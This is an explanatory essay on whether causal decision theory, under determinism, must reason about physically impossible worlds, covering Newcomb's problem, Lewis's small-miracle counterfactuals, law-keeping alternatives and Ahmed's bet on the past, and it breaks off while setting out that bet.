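# Causal and evidential counterfactuals: does causal decision theory reason about physically impossible worlds?

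## Causal and evidential decision theory under determinism

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose, given what she believes and what she wants. Most decision theorists hold that she should pick the act with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the act's possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. They disagree about which likelihoods to use. In evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, the agent asks how well she would expect things to go if she learned that she was going to do the act. In causal decision theory, which Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and others worked out from the early 1970s on, she asks what would happen if she did the act, holding fixed whatever it cannot influence.

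Holding things fixed becomes awkward if the laws of nature are deterministic, because the past and the laws then allow an agent only one act, the one she performs. Any description of her doing something else must include a different past, a broken law or a contradiction. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a harmless feature of all thinking about alternatives or a defect that makes causal decision theory recommend bad choices.

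### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that separated the two theories, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. She knows all this, and she knows that nothing she does today can change the forecast.

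| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The rows of the table are *acts*, the options the agent can choose. Decision theorists also treat an act as a proposition, here "she takes one box", so that she can have beliefs about it. The columns are *states*, ways the world might be in respects that the act does not influence. Each cell combines an act with a state and yields an *outcome*, which settles everything she cares about. Her *credence* in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1, and the *value* V of an outcome is a number that measures how much she wants it. Each dollar is worth one unit of value.

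The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) defines a *possible world* as a way the world could have been, specified in every detail. The outcome in each cell is then a set of possible worlds that the agent values equally.

The evidential value of an act A is

EV(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) · V(O),

where the sum runs over the outcomes O, and Cr(O | A) is her credence in O given A: of the credence she gives to A, the share that falls on worlds where O is also true. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works the sum for an agent who is 99% confident that the prediction is right, whichever act she considers:

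EV(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EV(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected payoff on the evidential calculation. With these prizes, it would still have the higher expected payoff with any predictor that is more than 50.05% reliable.

The causal calculation replaces conditional credences with credences in counterfactuals. A *counterfactual*, written A □→ O, is a statement of the form "if A were so, O would be so". On the usual account it is true if O holds in the worlds most like the actual one in which A holds. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the thought that a person weighing a major decision rationally asks, of each act, what would happen if she performed it. Their formula for the value of an act is

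U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ O) · V(O).

Let p be her credence that the million is in the opaque box. The predictor acted yesterday, so if the million is there, it would be there whether she took one box or two. Her credence that she would get $1,000,000 if she took one box is therefore simply p, and the sums are

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

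Two-boxing is worth exactly 1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever p is. The probability p depends on the predictor's reliability and on how likely she thinks she is to one-box, so both factors change the two values equally. If she thinks she is equally likely to do either, p is 0.5, and one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. If she is 90% sure that she will one-box, p rises to 0.892 and the values rise to 892,000 and 893,000.

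This result depends on excluding *backtracking* counterfactuals, which let the past differ to account for the imagined act. An example is the claim that if she took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and so the million would be there. Causal decision theorists exclude such counterfactuals because their theory concerns what an act would bring about, not what it would be a sign of.

Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether to take one box or both, and they still disagree. One-boxers note that people who took one box almost always left with $1,000,000, while people who took both almost always left with $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the standard reply in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class did not make them rich. Similarly, the one-boxers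 who found a million had been offered a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum. Two-boxers also imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. She would advise taking both boxes whether it is full or empty, and the agent knows this without hearing from her. An evidential reasoner who takes one box therefore goes against the advice they know a better-informed friend would give.

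Causal and evidential decision theory can conflict even without a predictor. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking does not cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Schwarz's example gives smoking without cancer a value of 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. If the agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains, the evidential values are −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so evidential decision theory recommends abstaining. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, because she is sure that it would leave her one unit better off whether or not she has the gene. Evidential theorists reply with the "tickle defence": in a realistic case she would already feel the craving, and smoking would give her no further evidence that she will get cancer. This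 reply weakens the smoking case as an objection to their theory, but it is harder to apply to cases like Newcomb's, which stipulate that the act itself remains evidence.

### Causal dominance and dependency hypotheses

The simplest argument for two-boxing is that the lower cell in each column of the table is better by $1,000. This argument requires no credences. But arguments of this form can go badly wrong. For example, a student might reason that she will either pass or fail her exam, that in each case she has more fun if she does not study, and that she should therefore not study. Her reasoning ignores the fact that studying affects whether she passes.

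*Causal dominance* closes that loophole by recommending the act that does better in every state the agent cannot influence. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, states the principle precisely for two acts and a proposition H. The agent should choose the second act if she is certain that she has no present influence over whether H is true, and if she strictly prefers every world where she does the second act to every world where she does the first, both among the worlds where H is true and among the worlds where H is false. In Newcomb's problem, H is "the million is in the box", and two-boxing meets these conditions. The conditions don't mention the predictor's reliability, and Howard Sobel, an early defender of causal decision theory, accordingly held that an infallible predictor would not change the answer.

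Evidential theorists reject the principle and can accuse the two-boxer of the student's mistake, and each camp thinks the other uses the wrong decision table. Evidential theorists think the columns must be *probabilistically* independent of the acts, meaning that the agent's credence in each column doesn't change when she learns which act she does. The Newcomb columns fail that test, because learning that she one-boxes raises her credence in the million to 0.99.

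Lewis gave the causal theory a more general form. In Lewis's *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, he allowed that the older theory was simple and elegant, and observed that it manages without any mention of causal relations. His remedy was to put the causal relations into the columns. A *dependency hypothesis* is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on her present acts. In Newcomb's problem there are two that matter. According to one, she would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both; according to the other, she would get nothing by taking one and $1,000 by taking both. She does not know which is true, but neither is up to her. Writing K for a dependency hypothesis, Lewis's formula is

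U(A) = Σ Cr(K) · V(A and K),

where V(A and K) is the value she expects given both the act and the hypothesis. The weights Cr(K) are the same for every act, and here they are p and 1 − p again, so the gap of 1,000 returns.

The extra generality matters when there is no fact about what an act would lead to. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines an agent offered a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then "she would lose $99" and "she would lose $100" are both false. The Gibbard–Harper formula multiplies each loss by a credence of zero, so the bet scores the same as not betting. Lewis avoids this by letting his hypotheses specify the chances that each act would produce.

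The two formulas agree when it is always determinate what would happen, given some minor assumptions about how finely one describes outcomes. Kment can therefore treat a counterexample to the simpler formula in such a case as a counterexample to Lewis's version and to James Joyce's later one. Gallow argues that all the founders of causal decision theory relied on counterfactuals or, in Brian Skyrms's case, accepted a counterfactual restatement. So a difficulty about what counterfactuals mean in a deterministic world probably affects more than one author's formula.

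### Two ways of supposing an act

The evidential and causal formulas share a structure that Elga sets out, building on work by Joyce. To evaluate an act A, the agent supposes that she does A and revises her credences accordingly, which yields a new set, Cr_A, that gives A itself a credence of 1. The value of A is the average value of the worlds, weighted by Cr_A. The formulas differ only in the *supposition rule*, which turns her ordinary credences into the ones she uses to evaluate the act.

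| Theory | Credence in outcome O on the supposition of A |
|---|---|
| Evidential | Cr(O \| A) |
| Causal, Gibbard and Harper | Cr(A □→ O) |
| Causal, Lewis | Σ Cr(K) · Cr(O \| A and K) |

We make both kinds of supposition in ordinary thought, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example. If we suppose that Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, we add that claim to our beliefs and adjust the others to fit. We know that Germany didn't use any, so we infer that something stopped it, perhaps sabotage. When we ask what would have happened if Germany had built them, we instead imagine changing the course of events at that one point and work out the consequences. We no longer hold fixed the fact that no bomb fell, so we conclude that Hitler would probably have used them.

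In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, evidential supposition gives probability 0.99 to the agent finding a million if she one-boxes, while causal supposition gives it p, her unconditional probability that the million is in the box. Both evaluate each option by considering only worlds where she takes it. Since she will take only one option, both theories have her give weight to worlds that are not actual. An objection to causal decision theory based merely on its use of non-actual worlds would therefore apply equally to evidential decision theory.

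Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws the same contrast using a list of equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of its causes. The evidential agent maximises expected utility conditional on the value of her act variable. The causal agent deletes the equation for her act, sets the variable directly, and computes what the remaining equations yield. Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, describes the causal method without equations. The agent imagines the universe as it is at the moment of action, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forward. Both methods separate the act from its causes. This is routine in a statistical model, but it is less clear what remains when the model covers the entire universe and the deleted equation was a consequence of physical law.

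### What determinism rules out

*Determinism* is the thesis that the full state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, logically entails everything about the world at all times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* uses the example of Ted, who fetches a beer when a football game comes on. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws entail the whole physical state of the world that afternoon, and therefore that Ted fetches the beer. This is a much stronger claim than that his thirst and the game led him to the fridge, which is compatible with any view of choice.

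Fatalism is the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does, whereas determinism is compatible with their happening *because* of what someone does. Determinism also doesn't imply that anyone can foresee events, since nobody could gather and process the data. An agent may therefore be certain that the past and the laws of nature fix her choice but have no idea which choice they fix. There is no agreement about whether determinism is true, but the puzzle for decision theory arises anyway, because an agent who gives determinism some credence still needs advice.

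In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara uses Lewis's definition, on which a system of laws is deterministic if any two worlds that obey it are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. Suppose that the actual laws are deterministic and that an agent raises her arm at noon today. Any world that obeys those laws and matches ours perfectly yesterday also matches ours at noon today, so she raises her arm there too. It would be contradictory to add that she keeps her arm down in that world. A coherent alternative in which she keeps her arm down must therefore either differ from our world in some way yesterday or break our laws at some point. If it obeys our laws, it must differ from our world at every earlier time, however remote, because the same argument applies to each of those times.

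Critics often express this by saying that causal decision theory reasons about impossible worlds. The phrase runs together three different things.

| Imagined world in which she keeps her arm down | Status |
|---|---|
| The actual laws hold throughout, and the past is different | Not actual, but physically possible |
| The past is the same until shortly before noon, and then an event breaks an actual law | Physically impossible, but consistent |
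| The past is the same and the actual laws hold without exception | Impossible under any laws |

The first world is merely an unrealised possibility. The second is *physically impossible*. On the standard definition, given by Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, a proposition is physically possible if and only if it is consistent with the laws of nature. A description can be inconsistent with those laws without contradicting itself, as a story about a planet with repulsive gravity is. Many philosophers think that the laws could have been different, so they take such a description to pick out a possible world with laws other than ours. The third description picks out no possible world. It describes what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* calls a way things could not have been.

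The act itself is physically possible in all three rows, since keeping one's arm down breaks no law of nature. The laws exclude that act only in combination with that particular past, so the question in each row is whether the combination is possible.

*Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics*, a blog post by jackmastermind, shows how the second row leads to the third. Its example is Chell, a deterministic robot who follows causal decision theory and faces Newcomb's problem. Chell imagines two scenarios that are identical until she acts, so in one of them she must break the laws of physics. But she also holds the laws fixed, because her choice does not cause them to change. The post concludes that she is imagining a contradictory world, with the same state and the same laws but a different act.

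The conclusion follows if a causal decision theorist insists on keeping both the state and the laws. Lewis, whose account most of them adopt, does not. In his account, the imagined world contains a *small miracle*, a local breach of *our* laws that allows the act, and its own laws are slightly different. That places it in the second row. The post is right that this is still uncomfortable, because the agent believes she has no more influence over the laws than over the past, and Lewis's worlds hold only the past fixed. On a minority view, necessitarianism, some or all of the actual laws could not have been otherwise. Someone who held this about all the laws could not appeal to the second row, since a breach of law would then be as impossible as a contradiction.

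### One act permitted, several compared

Determinism does not seem to get in the way of ordinary choices. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, start from the claim that rational agents face choices even when they take the possibility of determinism seriously. A person who becomes convinced of determinism over breakfast must still decide whether to have more toast, and to decide she has to consider both options. Only one is compatible with the past and the laws of nature, but she does not know which. She cannot wait to find out before she deliberates, because her deliberation is part of what leads to the act.

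Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, states the difficulty using dependency hypotheses. Let K be the true dependency hypothesis, and let A and B be the two acts. If determinism holds then, miracles aside, K is incompatible with at least one of the acts, say A. The value of A given K is then undefined, because it is an expectation conditional on something impossible. The agent is supposed to prefer A if it has more value than B given K, but she can't compare the two when one value is undefined. How serious this problem is depends on what K includes. "The million is in the box" is compatible with either choice. But Skyrms took his version of K to be a maximally specific account of the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence, and that account seems to include both the past and the laws, which together entail what she does.

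In the blog post *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces the problem to causal decision theory's requirement that the agent hold fixed the facts outside her control. These include the distant past and the laws of nature. One would expect whatever follows logically from such facts to be outside her control too, and under determinism her own act follows from the past and the laws together. But she has to vary her act to compare her options, so she cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed.

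An evidential reasoner avoids the problem in this form as long as she gives each act some credence. She then already regards some complete histories containing each act as ways the world may actually be, and she needs to consider only those. A causal reasoner has to construct her alternatives, so she must decide whether to let the past or the laws of nature vary, although she can influence neither. Arif Ahmed, a persistent critic of causal decision theory on this point, has designed bets whose payoffs depend on that decision.

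## What changes in an imagined alternative: the laws or the past

An agent leaves her umbrella at home, walks to work in the rain and arrives wet. "If she had taken the umbrella, she would have arrived dry" is presumably true. The truth of a counterfactual depends on the worlds most like ours in which its supposition holds, here the worlds in which she takes the umbrella. Worlds in which umbrellas are made of tissue paper are too unlike ours to count. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, states the condition more carefully. A □→ C is true if some world with both A and C is more similar to ours, overall, than any world with A but without C.

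Which counterfactuals are true then depends on what counts as similarity. In practice we keep the clouds, her route and the condition of the umbrella as they were, and we assume that water still runs off nylon. Kment sums up this practice in two conditions, that the closest worlds are like ours before the act and that they obey our laws. Under determinism, no world in which she takes the umbrella meets both conditions perfectly.

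### Why one of the two has to give

*Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) turns the conflict into an argument with three premises. Dorr's example is an extra blink, but an example with an umbrella works equally well.

- *Past*: some complete description H of the world's early history would still have been true if she had taken the umbrella.
- *Laws*: the actual laws L would still have been true if she had taken the umbrella.
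- *Closure*: if several things would have been true, then whatever follows from them would have been true as well.

If determinism holds, H and L together entail everything that happens, including that she left the umbrella at home. So, by Closure, if she had taken the umbrella, she would have left it at home. The same reasoning applies to every act that someone did not perform.

One could accept this conclusion and say that counterfactuals break down in a deterministic world. Dorr replies that we have no trouble with simple deterministic set-ups. Given a description of a row of dominoes, we can say which ones would fall if someone pushed the first, whether or not the laws are deterministic. Rejecting Closure doesn't look promising either. Its doubtful instances involve impossible suppositions or infinitely many premises, while the argument needs only a possible supposition and two premises,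 one about the past and one stating all the laws. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, offers a semantics on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different, and Daniel Nolan has explored the use of impossible worlds. Most philosophers, however, give up either Past or Laws.

### Lewis's small miracle

Lewis gave up Laws. In his simplest recipe, for an act at time t, the relevant worlds match ours exactly until shortly before t. They then go through a short transition, in which they differ from ours only as much as the act requires, and after t they obey our laws. Lewis included the transition to avoid sudden jumps. Without it, a match that lay a foot from the striking surface right up to t would have to cross that distance instantly to be struck at t.

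In the umbrella case, the imagined world is exactly like ours until a few seconds before the agent leaves the house. Then a few extra neurons fire, contrary to our laws of nature. She remembers the umbrella and picks it up, and from then on everything follows those laws. The rain falls as it actually did, and she stays dry.

Lewis thought the recipe worked for ordinary cases, but he did not want it as a definition. It gives no answer about suppositions that concern no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", and it rules out time travel without argument. He wanted the same verdicts to follow from a general standard of similarity between worlds. Kit Fine had raised a difficulty for this approach. Suppose the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" is true. A world in which he pressed it and the signal failed in the wire seems much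 more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war, so the similarity account seems to make the sentence false. Lewis compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button.

| What happens in the world | How it compares with ours |
|---|---|
| A tiny miracle in Nixon's brain, then lawful events and a holocaust | Perfect match until just before the act, at the cost of one small miracle |
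| No miracle at all | No perfect match at any time, however remote |
| A tiny miracle in his brain, and another that stops the signal | Afterwards only a rough match, since fingerprints, memories and a click on a tape remain |
| A tiny miracle in his brain, then a vast one that erases every trace | Perfect match before and after, at the cost of many different miracles in many places |

For Fine's sentence to be true, the world with the holocaust must be the closest. Lewis therefore proposed an order of priorities for judging closeness. The first is to avoid big, widespread violations of law, the second is to maximize the region that perfectly matches the actual world, and the third is to avoid even small, local violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing, even in matters we care about greatly.

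Lewis openly arrived at this ranking by starting with the counterfactuals we accept and looking for a similarity relation that would make them true. The ranking therefore organises our judgements, and is not independent evidence that a miracle belongs in the imagined world.

Lewis's ranking doesn't mention past or future. He thought the past came out as fixed because, in worlds like ours, a small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from ours, but bringing it back to a perfect match would take an enormous one, since every event leaves so many traces. Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that this fails for many ordinary irreversible processes. If we very slightly shift a few molecules in a pan with a fried egg and run the laws backwards from there, the egg will almost certainly not un-fry and return to its shell, because that depends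 on an extremely delicate arrangement of molecules. So there is a world in which nobody cracked the egg, and which needs only a small miracle to match ours perfectly from then on. Lewis's ranking gives us no reason to prefer a world that shares our past to this one. Anyone who wants to hold the past fixed can still go back to Lewis's simple recipe, but it assumes the asymmetry he hoped to explain.

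### Being able to break a law

On Lewis's account, a law would have been broken if the agent had taken her umbrella. This looks awkward if she was *able* to take it. Peter van Inwagen's "Consequence Argument" concludes that determinism would leave us unable to do anything other than what we do, since our acts follow from the laws and the remote past, and we have no power over either. Lewis answered it in a 1981 paper, "Are We Free to Break the Laws?", by separating two claims that are easy to confuse:

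- She is able to do something such that, if she did it, a law would have been broken.
- She is able to do something such that, if she did it, her act would itself break a law or would cause an event that did.

Lewis accepted the weaker claim and denied the stronger one. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would be able to break a law in the stronger sense, and nobody can do that. Picking up an umbrella breaks no law. The extra neurons fire before she picks it up, and their firing causes her act. Her act conflicts with the past and the laws taken together, but as Dorr notes in discussing this kind of ability, an event can conflict with a combination of facts without conflicting with any one of them.

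The conference abstract *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* defends Lewis against van Inwagen's charge that free action in a deterministic world would require the ability to perform miracles. But it also argues that Lewis's own view of laws prevents him from ruling out that we have this ability, and that fixing the problem requires a broadly conditional account of abilities.

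The distinction settles only part of the question for decision theory. An agent who considers taking her umbrella need not believe she has power over the laws. But Gibbard and Harper's formula weighs what *would be so* if she acted, whether or not her act would cause it. If she cares whether a particular law is true, the formula still counts a violation of that law that comes before her act.

### Keeping the laws and varying the past

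The opposite answer gives up Past. It holds that if the agent had taken her umbrella, the laws would have held without exception and the world would have been slightly different at every earlier time. In *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, Jonathan Bennett pointed out that banning miracles would deal with the Nixon problem, since no second miracle could then stop the signal.

Lewis objected that small differences soon grow into large ones in a world like ours, so a world that obeys our laws and in which Nixon presses the button might be very different from ours long before he presses it. We would then have little idea what else would have been different, and counterfactuals would be useless to us.

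Dorr's reply begins with a feature of our best deterministic theories, which is that their dynamics are continuous. Let p be the state of the universe at its start, and let Φ(x, p) be the state that the laws produce from p after a time x. Let d measure how far apart two states are. For any period T and any margin ε, however small, every starting state p′ that is close enough to p satisfies

d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε for all x from 0 to T.

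If the past is finite, some histories that obey the laws of nature stay as close to ours as we like from the beginning until this morning.

That does not yet give us a history in which she takes the umbrella. To get one, Dorr relies on the sensitivity to small differences that worried Lewis. Histories that have stayed extremely close until this morning can spread out over very different states within seconds. In physicists' models of a roulette wheel, tiny changes in the starting conditions are enough to land the ball on any number. Dorr thinks that the firing of neurons is similarly sensitive, so some of the histories that track ours until she reaches the door will include the firings that make her remember the umbrella. The argument depends on a conjecture from statistical mechanics that, given the present large-scale state of the world, its large-scale future is approximately independent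 of its large-scale past. Nobody has proved this even for a toy system, though physicists use it to derive equations that have proved very accurate.

Some suppositions require more than a microscopic change. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon, it would have had to be on a different path for weeks or perhaps years. Would astronomers have seen it coming, and would officials have ordered an evacuation? Dorr allows that one can say yes and accept that our first judgements about such cases are sometimes wrong. Or one can hold fixed only the approximate history of the Earth, and suppose that unlikely but lawful accidents kept the astronomers from noticing.

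David Albert and Barry Loewer reach a similar view from statistical mechanics. In *Counterfactuals and the second law*, Loewer distinguishes a *microstate*, which in classical physics gives the position and momentum of every particle, from a *macrostate*, which gives only quantities such as temperature and density in each small region. Many microstates realise the same macrostate. Albert and Loewer add two laws to the dynamics. The first is that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy, and the second is a uniform probability distribution over the microstates compatible with that macrostate. To find out what would happen if someone made a certain decision, they take the probabilities given that decision and the present macrostate. The agent's decision varies along with the microscopic facts, while the clouds and the umbrella are held fixed. Loewer (2020) uses this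 account in *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus* to rebuild Lewis's reply to van Inwagen, which he thinks was on the right track but rested on a defective theory of counterfactuals.

If the past would have been different had she chosen differently, does her choice *cause* the past? Dorr answers that Lewis faces the same question, because his transition period also makes some earlier events depend on a later one, if only for a few seconds. Avoiding this altogether would require an instantaneous change, so that someone who was in the kitchen until noon would have teleported into the car if she had started driving at noon. Dorr concludes that everyone should accept that earlier events sometimes counterfactually depend on later ones without being caused by them.

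The first of two arguments for keeping the laws comes from *Knowledge, counterfactuals, and determinism* (Goodman 2014). Goodman imagines a scientist who comes to know that a deterministic theory is true. Long afterwards, a fair coin lands tails. It could easily have landed heads, and she would still have believed the theory for the same reasons. But on Lewis's account, if the coin had landed heads, the theory would have been false. So she could easily have reached a false belief by the same reasoning, and on a common view that is incompatible with knowledge. If Lewis were right, nobody could ever come to know a deterministic theory by scientific means, which Goodman finds absurd. A follower of Lewis could resist by denying that a world "could easily have been" actual merely because it is the closest one in which the coin lands heads. Goodman assumes principles that rule out this reply and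 leaves their defence for elsewhere.

Dorr's example is Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law, L, which is in fact true. He is debating Nancy, who maintains that L has exceptions. If the past would have been the same whatever anyone did that evening, then L would have been false if anything about the debate had been different. So if someone had given Frank a glass of water, he would have devoted his career to a mistake, which hardly anyone would accept. Frank could also console himself after any blunder by thinking that his life's work would have been mistaken if he had acted better.

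Dorr considers whether an equally strange case can be built against the law-keepers, and imagines Lavinia, who has staked her career on the claim that the exact truth about the first million years of history, together with L, entails that there is no glass of water on this lectern tonight. On the law-keeping view, if there had been a glass of water there, her career would have been a mistake. But this is much easier to accept, because she chose to stake her career on a claim about that lectern. People can state simple laws and care about them, but a physical description of the early universe that settled where a glass stands tonight would be far too complicated for anyone to grasp.

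### Interventions and backtracking in causal models

Statisticians and computer scientists face the same choice on a smaller scale. Their causal models have background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and equations that compute everything else. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, use a model with three equations:

X := U_X

Y := X + U_Y

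Z := X + Y + U_Z

Suppose we observe that X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2. The background values U_X, U_Y and U_Z must then be 1, 1 and −1. Now suppose we ask what would have happened if Y had been 3. An *intervention* keeps the background values and replaces the equation for Y with "Y := 3". A *backtracking* query keeps all the equations and changes the background values so that Y comes out as 3. Many different changes would do this.

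| What changes | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| The equation for Y (intervention) | 1 | 3 |
| U_Y rises to 2 | 1 | 3 |
| U_X rises to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| U_X and U_Y both rise to 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The intervention corresponds to Lewis's miracle, and backtracking corresponds to the law-keeping view. If the only change is to U_Y, which stands for whatever influences Y without influencing X, backtracking gives the same answer as the intervention. This helps to explain why the two philosophical accounts so rarely disagree in practice. In Sjölander's model of the smoking case, a similar term covers everything, other than the gene, that helps determine whether a person smokes. When an act has private background factors of this kind, such as a few stray neural firings, a law-keeper can change those factors and keep everything else the same. If the gene alone determined who smoked, a smoker would lack the gene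 in any lawful alternative in which she abstained.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues think that backtracking suits different tasks from interventions, and they do not want it to replace them. They cite experiments in which people switched between the two depending on the context.

An intervention on a model need not break any law of nature. Judea Pearl, who developed this framework, preferred to speak of minor surgery on a model where Lewis spoke of miracles. A model of smoking leaves out most of the world, so an experimenter could set the smoking variable from outside the model without breaking any law. But nothing lies outside a model of the entire universe, so if its equations are the laws of physics, overriding one of them does break a law.

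### Laws that permit only one history

The law-keeping account moves from the actual history to a nearby one that obeys the same laws, so those laws must permit more than one history. Ordinary deterministic laws do, since different initial states lead to different histories. *Strong Determinism* (Chen 2022) examines laws that permit exactly one. A deterministic theory can be turned into such a theory by adding a "law" that lists the position and momentum of every particle at one moment, but this takes 6N numbers for N particles, and we expect laws to be simple. Chen avoids this problem with the "Everettian Wentaculus", which combines the many-worlds version of quantum mechanics, in which history branches and all the branches are real, with a simple law that fixes the initial state of the universe.

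Under strong determinism, the actual history is the only lawful one. If we consider only lawful worlds, then on the standard semantics every counterfactual about an undone act is *vacuously* true. If the agent doesn't take her umbrella, it is true both that she would have arrived dry if she had taken it and that she would have arrived wet. Gibbard and Harper's formula then fails, because its weights can add up to more than 1. Suppose she is certain of strong determinism and has credence 0.7 that she will take the umbrella. The remaining 0.3 counts towards both "she would arrive dry" and "she would arrive wet", so the weights for taking it add up to 1.3.

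Chen lists some possible responses. One could accept the vacuous counterfactuals and look elsewhere for the direction of causation. One could apply counterfactuals only to parts of the universe, or to differences between branches. Or one could allow worlds that break the laws, as Lewis already does. So small miracles remain available under strong determinism, while the law-keeping account needs something extra. An evidential reasoner can carry on as before, provided she can't work out which history the laws permit, because both acts are then still possible as far as she knows.

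### Coarse states and detailed ones

Before the agent leaves the house, her credence in rain is 0.4 whichever act she considers. She values the possible outcomes as follows.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 |

Taking it is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2, and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. She should take it.

"Rain" is a coarse state. Many detailed states of the world at dawn lead to rain that morning, and unless the laws are strongly deterministic, some of these lead lawfully to her taking the umbrella and others to her leaving it. Loewer makes a similar point about the weather itself, that the present macrostate may give substantial chances both to rain tomorrow and to no rain. All four cells of her table therefore contain lawful histories. This changes if we replace "rain" with fully detailed states. Let D1 and D2 be two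 such states that both lead to rain, and hold the laws fixed.

| | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | A lawful history | Nothing |
| Leave it | Nothing | A lawful history |

Suppose D2 is the actual state and we ask what would happen if she took the umbrella. We can't consistently keep both D2 and the laws while supposing that she takes it. Lewis keeps D2 and allows a few neurons to misfire. Someone who keeps the laws instead replaces D2 with a state like D1 that differs from it only microscopically. In both imagined worlds it rains, she has the umbrella, and the outcome is worth 6 to her.

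Causal decision theory reasons about physically impossible worlds in Lewis's version, but not in the version that keeps the laws fixed and changes the past. Neither version involves a contradiction. Suppose an agent is certain of determinism and has credence 0.7 that she will take her umbrella. In Lewis's version, the act she actually performs requires no miracle, because the closest world where she performs it is the actual one. The other act requires a miracle that breaks the actual laws. Worlds with such a miracle therefore get 0.3 of the weight when she evaluates taking the umbrella and 0.7 when she evaluates leaving it.

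In the umbrella case the miracle does no harm, because it doesn't affect the rain and she doesn't care whether her neurons obey the laws exactly. Frank does care. Suppose that he faces the same choice, that he is certain of L, and that having devoted his career to a mistake would cost him 1,000 units. On Lewis's account, L would have been false if he had done whichever act he does not do. If his credence that he will take the umbrella is 0.7, the values are

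U(take) = 7.2 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −292.8

U(leave) = 6 − 0.7 × 1,000 = −694

If instead his credence that he will *leave* it is 0.7, they are

U(take) = 7.2 − 0.7 × 1,000 = −692.8

U(leave) = 6 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −294

Frank should do whatever he already expects to do, and the rain hardly matters. Dorr makes the same point with a version of Frank who buys ten lottery tickets whenever he goes out, and who has reason to buy them again simply because he expects to. The law-keeping account avoids this result, since L would have been true whatever Frank did. But that account also has trouble with Kment's bet on whether the laws and yesterday's actual state of the world together necessitate a particular act. Nancy would be even worse off than Frank if he convinced her that L is true. She would wish that she had not spent her career denying L, and L would have been false if she had acted differently, so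 whichever act she expected to perform, she would have reason to prefer the other.

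## A bet on the past that causal decision theory loses

Frank has an unusual stake in whether a law is true. Ahmed found a problem for anyone who believes in determinism and values money. He set it out in the manuscript *Causal Decision Theory is false*, which appeared as an article in 2014, and in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, published the same year.

### The bet and its wording

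Billy tells Suzie that he has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it, and that she must choose between two bets. If she raises her hand, she stakes $1 on P at odds of 10 to 1. If she lowers it, she stakes $10 on P at odds of 1 to 10.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| A1: raise the hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| A2: lower the hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Before Suzie chooses, Billy tells her that P is, roughly, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet. She is certain that determinism is true, and she believes Billy.

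Ahmed then makes P more exact. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC and the actual world's laws of nature together determine that Suzie now lowers her hand. They "determine" this if she lowers her hand in every possible world where that state and those laws both hold. He prefers this to saying that one could deduce her act from them, because a list of physical quantities and equations probably wouldn't mention hands.

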